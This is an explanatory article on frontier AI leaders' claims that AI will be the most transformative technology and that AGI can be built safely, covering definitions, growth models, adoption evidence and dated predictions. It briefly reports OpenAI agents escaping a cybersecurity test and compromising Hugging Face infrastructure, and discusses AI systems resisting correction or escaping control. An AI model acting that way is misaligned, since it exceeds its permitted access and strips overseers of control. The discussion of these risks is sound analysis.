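# The claims that AI will be the most transformative technology and that AGI can be built safely

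## The two claims and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work otherwise requiring human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. A few companies build the most capable systems: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. People call them frontier companies because they train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

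Their leaders claim that AI will soon change the world more than any earlier technology, and that people can build even very powerful AI without grave harm. The two claims need separate treatment because serious people accept either one while rejecting the other. They are easy to mistake for a single optimistic view because they often appear in the same essay or interview.

### What a frontier model is

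An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and outputs a prediction. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer gives the model an enormous body of text and has it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months.

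Developers can measure how well a model guesses the next word by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is still choosing. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In its November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and proposes it, alongside other tests, as a basis for industry safety thresholds.

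Prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add computing power and data, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he writes that more than a decade of evidence supports them. The laws themselves describe only error. Developers have observed in one model after another that lower error has also brought broader ability, but no law guarantees that this will continue.

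Pretraining alone produces a model that is good at continuing text but awkward at nearly everything else. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers can also turn the finished model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it carries out a job of many steps without a person directing each one.

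The developer picks the data, the tasks and the scoring, but no one writes down, rule by rule, what the model will do, so the developer must test it to find out how it behaves. Much of the dispute over safety starts from this fact.

### AGI, superintelligence and the ways they could do harm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Companies define it differently, and OpenAI alone has used two definitions. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on OpenAI's website, defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

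A system that beats every human on tests of reasoning but goes off course unless a person checks each step could well be AGI by the website's wording. It would fail the Charter's definition, which requires autonomy and success at work. Read literally, the Charter's phrase also covers nursing and plumbing, which a definition based on mental work leaves out. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) notes that AGI has no universally agreed definition, though it remains Google DeepMind's guiding ambition. Two executives who give dates for AGI ten years apart may therefore agree about the facts but define the term differently. Amodei mostly avoids the term and writes of "powerful AI", which he pictures as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

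Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI, AI was already speeding up parts of the company's research but the fully autonomous loop was not happening. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system resembles a human mind.

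Three more terms are central to discussions of harm. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a working AI system, for instance by using it to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

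Better alignment does not automatically solve the other two problems, misuse and loss of control. A system that faithfully does what its user intends is more dangerous when that user intends a massacre, so developers add safeguards that make models refuse some requests. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, because a system with aims its makers never intended could resist correction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and test, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

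OpenAI goes further in its November essay, conceding that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also warned of harm from a system under firm control. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that a single company, person or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on everyone else.

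### The claims, stated exactly

The transformation claim is that advanced AI will change human life more than any earlier technology, and soon.

The safety claim is that developers can build AGI without significant harm, provided they take enough care.

Company leaders make stronger and weaker versions of the transformation claim. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, made the strongest version when he wrote that the things AI lets people do will "dwarf" anything that steam engines or electricity made possible, though he gave no date in that sentence. Amodei, in his June essay, thinks another year or two of scaling would probably bring powerful AI, but his comparison is more modest. He expects AI to reshape politics and economies as much as nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution did, not more. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, called AI "probably the most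 important technology of our time" in an interview that Mathur (2026) summarised in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Read literally, this compares AI only with other present-day technologies.

Amodei states the safety claim most plainly, writing that developers can never bring the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's strategy, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

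OpenAI's wording is more guarded. The Charter commits the company to attempt to build safe and beneficial AGI, and Altman's April essay describes a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that "minimizes harm", but neither promises success. Altman also writes that no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone. He gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and wants defences against this threat across the whole of society. Amodei likewise writes that the size of the risk depends on the societies that govern AI as well as on the people who build it. Both men, then, hold that AGI can be built safely only if developers are careful and governments and other institutions do their part.

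Neither claim implies the other. If a superintelligence arrived in 2030, escaped human control and killed everyone, and no amount of care could have prevented it, the transformation claim would be true and the safety claim false. If AGI instead arrived in 2090, businesses adopted it slowly and it did little damage, the safety claim would be true and the transformation claim false. Many people still think that a more powerful technology is harder to make safe, but that is a judgement about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

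The safety claim is also conditional, which is easy to forget in conversation. The claim is that developers could build AGI safely if they took enough care, and it leaves open whether any company will. A disaster at a careless company would not refute it, and accepting it is not enough reason to feel safe.

### Who accepts which

Most frontier AI companies accept both claims. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley agree that superintelligence would change everything but deny that careful development would make it safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and think that society can manage the harm. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, and allied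 critics think the promise of AGI is inflated and that AI is already doing damage, for example to workers.

| | Accepts the safety claim, or thinks the harm manageable | Rejects the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the transformation claim** | Most frontier companies | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| **Rejects the transformation claim** | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Now Institute and allied critics |

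The grid simplifies these positions. Narayanan and Kapoor share a column with the companies, but their confidence rests largely on ordinary institutions and slow adoption, while the companies stress developers' skill. Yudkowsky and Soares give no firm date for superintelligence, so they accept the predicted size of the change more readily than the claim that it will come soon. People in the companies' cell disagree sharply about what building AGI carefully requires.

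### What the companies' leaders have said

The best-known joint statement by such leaders is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported that more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed. Among them were Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, who then headed Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, also signed. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not. A forum post of the time, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, remarked on the absence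 of Meta's executives.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes no probability of extinction, no explanation of how it would happen and no call to stop developing AI. A person can sign it and also believe that AGI can be built safely, if they think the risk is real and that care can reduce it. People sometimes cite the statement, however, as an admission that AGI cannot be safe.

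Three and a half years later, the three chief executives who signed all want some form of pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. On November 30, 2026, Amodei called a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, but said developers must slow down enough to steer safely. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender human control. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown. He became Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist in August, and backed Amodei's call in September.

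The other leaders' statements here were all made in September 2026 and come from a Reuters survey of September 21, which TimesLIVE carried. Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing with the words "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to train its models at a safe pace on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, wrote that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is an immense challenge, and that it may be impossible if the system believes itself conscious and entitled to rights. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of these companies buy, told CBS News that there was "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that existing liability law should come before new rules. Huang resigned in November and returned as chief executive on November 23,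 according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026).

Amodei and Altman have backed their words with some delays to their own companies' work. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. But the two men propose different kinds of measures. Amodei's mostly concern speed and oversight, and include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to train its successor. Altman's include a limit, though an adjustable one, on how far machines should surpass people.

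### What AI systems can do in late 2026

ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022. Four years later, The Business Times reported that the technology had gone from giving short replies to finding security flaws in software and proposing solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. Amodei wrote in June that models that could barely produce a coherent line of code four years earlier now write most of the code at major AI companies. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard, agents can complete some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and its model Astra, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every step. These are largely the companies' own reports about their own products, but some of the evidence is harder to dismiss as advertising. In July,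 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kavukcuoglu said in November that Google's models increasingly help develop the next generation, and that the company would keep people overseeing the process because it worries about losing control.

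## What would make AI the most transformative technology

Whether AI could change the world more than any earlier technology depends partly on what counts as changing the world. Economists and AI researchers use at least three standards, and a technology can meet some but not others.

### Three standards for a transformative technology

The easiest standard to meet is that of a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it, such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps getting better and cheaper, and helps people invent further products and processes. Steam power, electricity and computers all qualify, but the label does not rank them by how transformative they are. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology had not matched electricity, whereas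 Jovanovic and Rousseau found the electricity and information technology eras similar.

The standard for transformative AI is much more demanding. AI must bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out this standard in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that planned to make AI risk a priority. Dario Amodei was one of his technical advisers.

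Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is being able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition. The second is being able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. The third is for an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself. The second condition concerns only ability, so a system could meet it before any employer had used it or any economic statistic had changed.

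Open Philanthropy later found that most people misunderstood the definition, partly because they had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show how large a change it meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than those that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy thought developments over a few decades might make an equally large change from AI inevitable, though it did not expect the full change to appear in that time. Similarly, the effects of industrialisation may have been inevitable by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead.

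*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines three levels of transformative AI. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. *Narrowly transformative* AI changes one domain, such as warfare or education. *Transformative* AI changes most important aspects of life, as general-purpose technologies do. *Radically transformative* AI also shifts measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

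Electricity is a general-purpose technology that runs almost everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to do without it now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. They still place it on the middle level, because it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did. Electricity alone also falls short of Karnofsky's standard.

The printing press is a harder case. A press does only one job, but printed books changed religion, science, law and government, so whether it was pervasive depends on how strictly the word is defined. Open Philanthropy's chart shows no jump around 1450 comparable to the one after 1800. Someone who thinks industrialisation was impossible without cheap books might partly credit the press for that later jump, and so consider it much more important.

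Nuclear weapons have too few uses to count as a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them as the model for narrow transformation because the weapons permanently changed how great powers think about war. If technologies were ranked by the most damage they could do within hours, nuclear weapons would come first and electricity would rank very low.

| | General-purpose technology? | Comparable to the industrial revolution? | Level on the graded scale |
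|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | Yes | Not alone | Transformative |
| **Printing press** | Arguable | Only with credit for what followed | Transformative, if its effects were broad enough |
| **Nuclear weapons** | No | Not so far | Narrowly transformative |

The claim also depends on what counts as a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has reached the top level by itself. The steam engine is a candidate, but historians disagree about how much it mattered alone, and both great revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies. AI could therefore be more transformative than any single earlier invention and still change life less than the industrial revolution did. AI is arguably a cluster too, since the name covers language models, computer vision and robotics, so comparing all of it with one invention slightly favors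 AI.

### The leaders' comparisons

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, compares AI with fire and electricity. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) reports that he called it "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" at Davos in January 2018. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, notes that he was still making the comparison five years later. His reason was that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is". That explains why AI might matter a great deal, but it gives no way to check whether it does. To be more transformative than electricity, AI would only have to be a somewhat better general-purpose technology. Fire came before writing and wages, so nobody can measure its effects, and Gruetzemacher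 and Whittlestone themselves ask what the comparison means.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more specific in an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, saying that AGI could have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution, ten times faster. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as expecting it to unfold "over a decade instead of a century". This would meet even Karnofsky's standard, but the claim leaves "impact" undefined. If, for illustration, the industrial revolution doubled income per person in a century, ten times that increase would multiply income by 11, which over a decade would take growth of about 27% a year. Ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024, which would take growth of 100% a year. Either way, Hassabis would be predicting growth that no large economy has sustained. In the same interview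 he called AI "maybe the general purpose technology", which is a much weaker claim.

Sam Altman's remark that AI will dwarf steam engines and electricity is about what people will be able to do with it. He could be right even if national income barely changed, for example if everyone had an excellent private tutor and doctor at almost no cost. He also predicts universal prosperity, but says it may require new economic models and huge amounts of computing infrastructure.

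Jones (2026) opens *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with a claim much like the companies' own, that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", but then argues that bottlenecks will delay the large gains. He disagrees with the companies mainly about how soon those gains will come.

### The argument for explosive growth

Economic growth is the usual measure of how transformative a technology is because statisticians can compare it across centuries. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and grows by about a third in a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and becomes nearly 14 times larger in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when the world's annual output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds after disasters.

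The argument starts with why economic growth is usually steady. A company can use its profits to buy more machines, but it cannot manufacture more workers. If it doubles its machines but keeps the same staff, some machines stand idle and output less than doubles, so each further investment brings a smaller gain.

AI that could do a worker's job would remove this limit. The company could buy labour as it buys machines, and could double its output by doubling both. It could reinvest the extra output in more machines and AI workers, so the whole workforce would grow as fast as investment allowed.

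Some of the AI workers could do research. A better chip design or manufacturing process makes every machine and AI worker more productive, and the whole economy can use the same discovery at once. Doubling all inputs, including research, would then more than double output. The extra output would pay for more AI researchers, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

Erdil and Besiroglu write this model as Y = AK^β, where Y is output, K is capital (which now includes AI workers), and A is the level of technology. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. Technology improves when people or machines invest in research, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The parameter λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates without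 limit if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the United States, based on a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth would then explode for any β above 0.68, a fairly weak requirement. If β were 1, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about a quarter. The same feedback may have operated through population growth for most of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas. By this account, it ended around 1900 because richer families began to have fewer children.

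Their next argument does not rely on research. If AI workers were cheap enough to build, their numbers alone could grow fast enough to push economic growth past 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI that does one person's work would cost about $15,000. They get this figure by dividing an estimate of the computation a human brain does in a year by the computation a dollar's worth of hardware does in a year. At that price, an economy would have to save and invest about 20% of its output to grow that fast, and Western countries have often saved and invested that much. The $15,000 figure depends on AI software using computation as efficiently as the brain does, and nobody knows whether it will. Their last argument, which is weaker, is that automating many jobs within a few years would cause a large jump in output, though perhaps only a temporary one.

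Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that number. Standard growth theory predicts explosive growth if AI can replace labour across all or most tasks. But that condition is very demanding, and the theory's models have been right only about economies in which people did most of the work.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

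Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches a far smaller number by estimating how AI will affect existing tasks over the next ten years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) measures total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there.

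*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, gives the sources of the first two numbers. One study estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. Another found that automating a task would be worth the money in about 23% of such cases. Multiplying 20% by 23% leaves about 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu's published result, a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, then implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks:

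0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064, or about 0.64%, with the small difference due to rounding.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains, the studies of cost savings cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. National income would rise slightly more than productivity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the midpoint of Acemoglu's range for GDP, 1.25% over ten years, or about 0.12% a year. Its highest-growth scenario comes from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade.

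The calculation is simple to check, but every factor in it is open to dispute. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and found a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. Both of Acemoglu's early factors look dated, since the exposure study appeared in 2023 and AI systems can now do far more.

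Even if all three factors in his estimate were twice as large, however, the gain would be only about 5% over ten years, far short of explosive growth. The larger disagreement concerns what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels. The formula adds up savings on work that people already do, and it has no term for an AI that discovers a new drug or designs a better chip. It gives a reasonable estimate of what cheaper office work would be worth over a decade, but it cannot predict the effects of AGI.

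### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Other economists do include AI research in their models and still expect slow growth, because of bottlenecks. If an economy made only reports, and each report took half an hour of writing and half an hour of meetings with the client, a worker would finish one report an hour. If AI made the writing ten times faster, a report would take 33 minutes and the worker would finish about 1.8 an hour. If AI made the writing a hundred times faster, the worker would finish about 1.98. Even if the writing took no time, the meetings would limit the worker to two reports an hour.

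In this economy, output is the harmonic mean of the productivities *a* and *b* at the two tasks, or 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*). When both are 1, output is 1. If *a* becomes unlimited while *b* stays at 1, 1/*a* falls to zero and output rises to 2*b*, or 2, so unlimited ability at half the work only doubles output.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a full model on this idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks weak links. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy. Their model then multiplies output by

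(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. When it is near zero, production works like a recipe in which extra flour cannot replace missing eggs. When it is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited. With σ and *s* both at one half, the formula gives the same doubling as the reports.

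| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work, a third of the economy | +14% | +50% | +238% |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited cognitive labour would raise American output by about 19% (their preliminary paper rounds this to 18%). That is worth several years of ordinary growth but is far from explosive. If AI did 95% of all tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise about 3.6 times and then stop, because people would still have to do the other 5%. Those tasks might include comforting a confused patient at night, rewiring an old house or running a kindergarten class.

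History gives the theory some support. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, cars, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though the person using it is not 100 million times more productive. The post suggests that all those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%.

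Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if businesses had automated only the tasks they had already automated by then. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, and little came from improving machines that did the same tasks. If this is right, a model that writes code ten times faster matters less than one that can take over a job no machine could do before.

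Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060, which means the model has broken down. In both cases, growth explodes only if AI removes the last weak links.

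These forecasts rely partly on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, a step they themselves call "heroic." They estimate that in the wider economy, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points. The weak-links argument still holds, but the forecasts' exact dates are unreliable.

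Believers in explosive growth reply that a bottleneck matters only while it lasts. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Scarcity also gives companies a reason to remove the remaining bottlenecks. If client meetings were the only thing holding back every consultancy, companies would spend heavily on automating or shortening them.

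Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists consider serious constraints, while AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within decades or even years. Both sides can be sincere because they may be measuring different things. In the report-making economy, AI researchers see a revolution because writing becomes a hundred times faster, while economists count finished reports and find that output has doubled.

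I find it hard to avoid the conclusion that the dispute is about the last tasks.

If AI and robots can eventually do every job that people need done, growth models point towards explosive economic growth. If even a few essential jobs stay with people, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people get better at those jobs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour and of computing power for experiments and training as bottlenecks in AI research.

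### What growth figures miss

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the companies' best-known account of the benefits, Amodei also allows for bottlenecks. He asks how much more a very intelligent system could achieve when intelligence is not the only limit. Cells take time to grow, experiments need data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that these limits would leave it little to add.

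His main prediction is that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the medical progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100, including cures for most cancers and the prevention of nearly all natural infectious diseases. He also describes a hopeful scenario in which the economies of poorer countries grow by about 20% a year, but he is less sure of it because greater intelligence can't fix corruption and weak institutions as easily. These are one executive's informed guesses, and he offers no model that others could use to derive the numbers.

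AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example of both the promise and the limits of AI. In the interview with McDowell's programme, Hassabis said that fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures, and that AlphaFold then predicted about 200 million. By his count, three million researchers use the results. Google DeepMind gave the structures away, so they add little to measured national income, although they may prove very valuable. Even with these structures, a drug company still has to find a molecule that works, test it on patients and wait for the results.

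Growth figures can also miss disasters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Jones adds that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also bring its dangers sooner, because a chain fails when a single link breaks. An AI would have to improve almost every part of an economy to cause explosive growth, but a criminal could do enormous damage with one that was good only at hacking banks.

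### How quickly people put AI to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a brilliant invention takes decades to change an economy. They divide the process into the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption, and the slow changes organisations make to benefit. Better models speed up only the early part of this process. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they can accept that AI is a general-purpose technology, but they reject the claim that it will transform the economy soon.

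Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first, when they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

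Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies because so many information systems already use it. ChatGPT reached a huge number of people through phones and computers they already owned. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a tool is different from depending on it. They point to a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only a small fraction of their working hours.

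A better reply is that an AI agent might fit into an office much as a new employee does, with an email account and access to the files, whereas factories had to be rearranged to get the full benefit of electric motors. Companies that build AI can also use it in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Still, somebody has to check the work and take responsibility for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats this checking as the ultimate weak link, because even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that is necessary human oversight would limit how much gets done.

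Slow diffusion also makes current statistics hard to interpret. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the productivity J-curve, an idea from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly do not count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore look poor for years before it rises. Weak productivity figures in 2026 may mean the gains are still to come, or that they are small.

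### The evidence from 2026

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Weak links would produce this pattern. In the report-making economy, making some of the work 2.8 times faster would raise output by 30% if that work originally took a little over a third of the total time. But coding activity is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can make many changes that achieve little. Downloads are also a poor measure of value, since a program written for one hospital may matter a great deal there. The study is good evidence that more code does not bring an equal increase in finished software, but it cannot show how long the gap will last once agents also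 test, package and maintain what they write.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed flat at 37%. Adoption grew faster than reported profits, but the earnings question counts companies, so a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would not change the total. The answers are also self-reported. And if competition passes savings on to customers as lower prices, AI may help the economy without raising profits.

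The US Census Bureau has the broadest evidence, because it surveys businesses of all sizes. The share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same survey question, according to figures published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. If that pace continued, half of American businesses would be using AI in a little under five years. That is faster than the spread of electricity, which took decades, but almost four in five businesses still don't use AI nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its operations around AI agents also both count equally as users, so the survey can measure how widely AI has spread but provides very little information about how much work it does.

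## Whether transformative AI is near

People who say that transformative AI is near may be predicting any of three events. A company could have a system, perhaps unreleased, that can do most mental work. Employers could hand most mental work over to such systems. Or the change could show up in wages, prices and national income. These events could be decades apart, because adoption is slow and bottlenecks hold back growth.

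Suppose a company finishes such a system in 2028, AI does most mental work by 2040, and economic growth doubles by 2050. A chief executive who predicted 2028 and an economist who predicted 2050 would both be right, even though their dates are 22 years apart. Amodei's June forecast of powerful AI is about capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is mostly about adoption and its effects. They disagree with Amodei about other things, but these dates are compatible.

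As of December 2026, people still do most mental work, and no large economy's growth rate has visibly changed. It is harder for outsiders to know whether an unreleased system could already do most of that work.

### What the leaders predicted

Five leaders have made enough predictions with dates to have a track record. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman, published his on his blog. Musk gave his to *The New York Times* in 2020 and to the investor Nicolai Tangen in 2024. Amodei made his on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and at the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman's come from his blog and a post on X, and Hassabis's come from a press briefing in London.

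| Who and when | Wording | Event | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legg**, December 2011 | Human-level AGI, with "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Capability | Open, though his likeliest single year has passed |
| **Musk**, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | Capability | Missed |
| **Amodei**, August 2023 | A model that seems "like a generally well educated human" for an hour, in "two or three years" | Capability | Roughly right |
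| **Musk**, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | Capability | Missed |
| **Altman**, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days" | Capability | Open into the 2030s |
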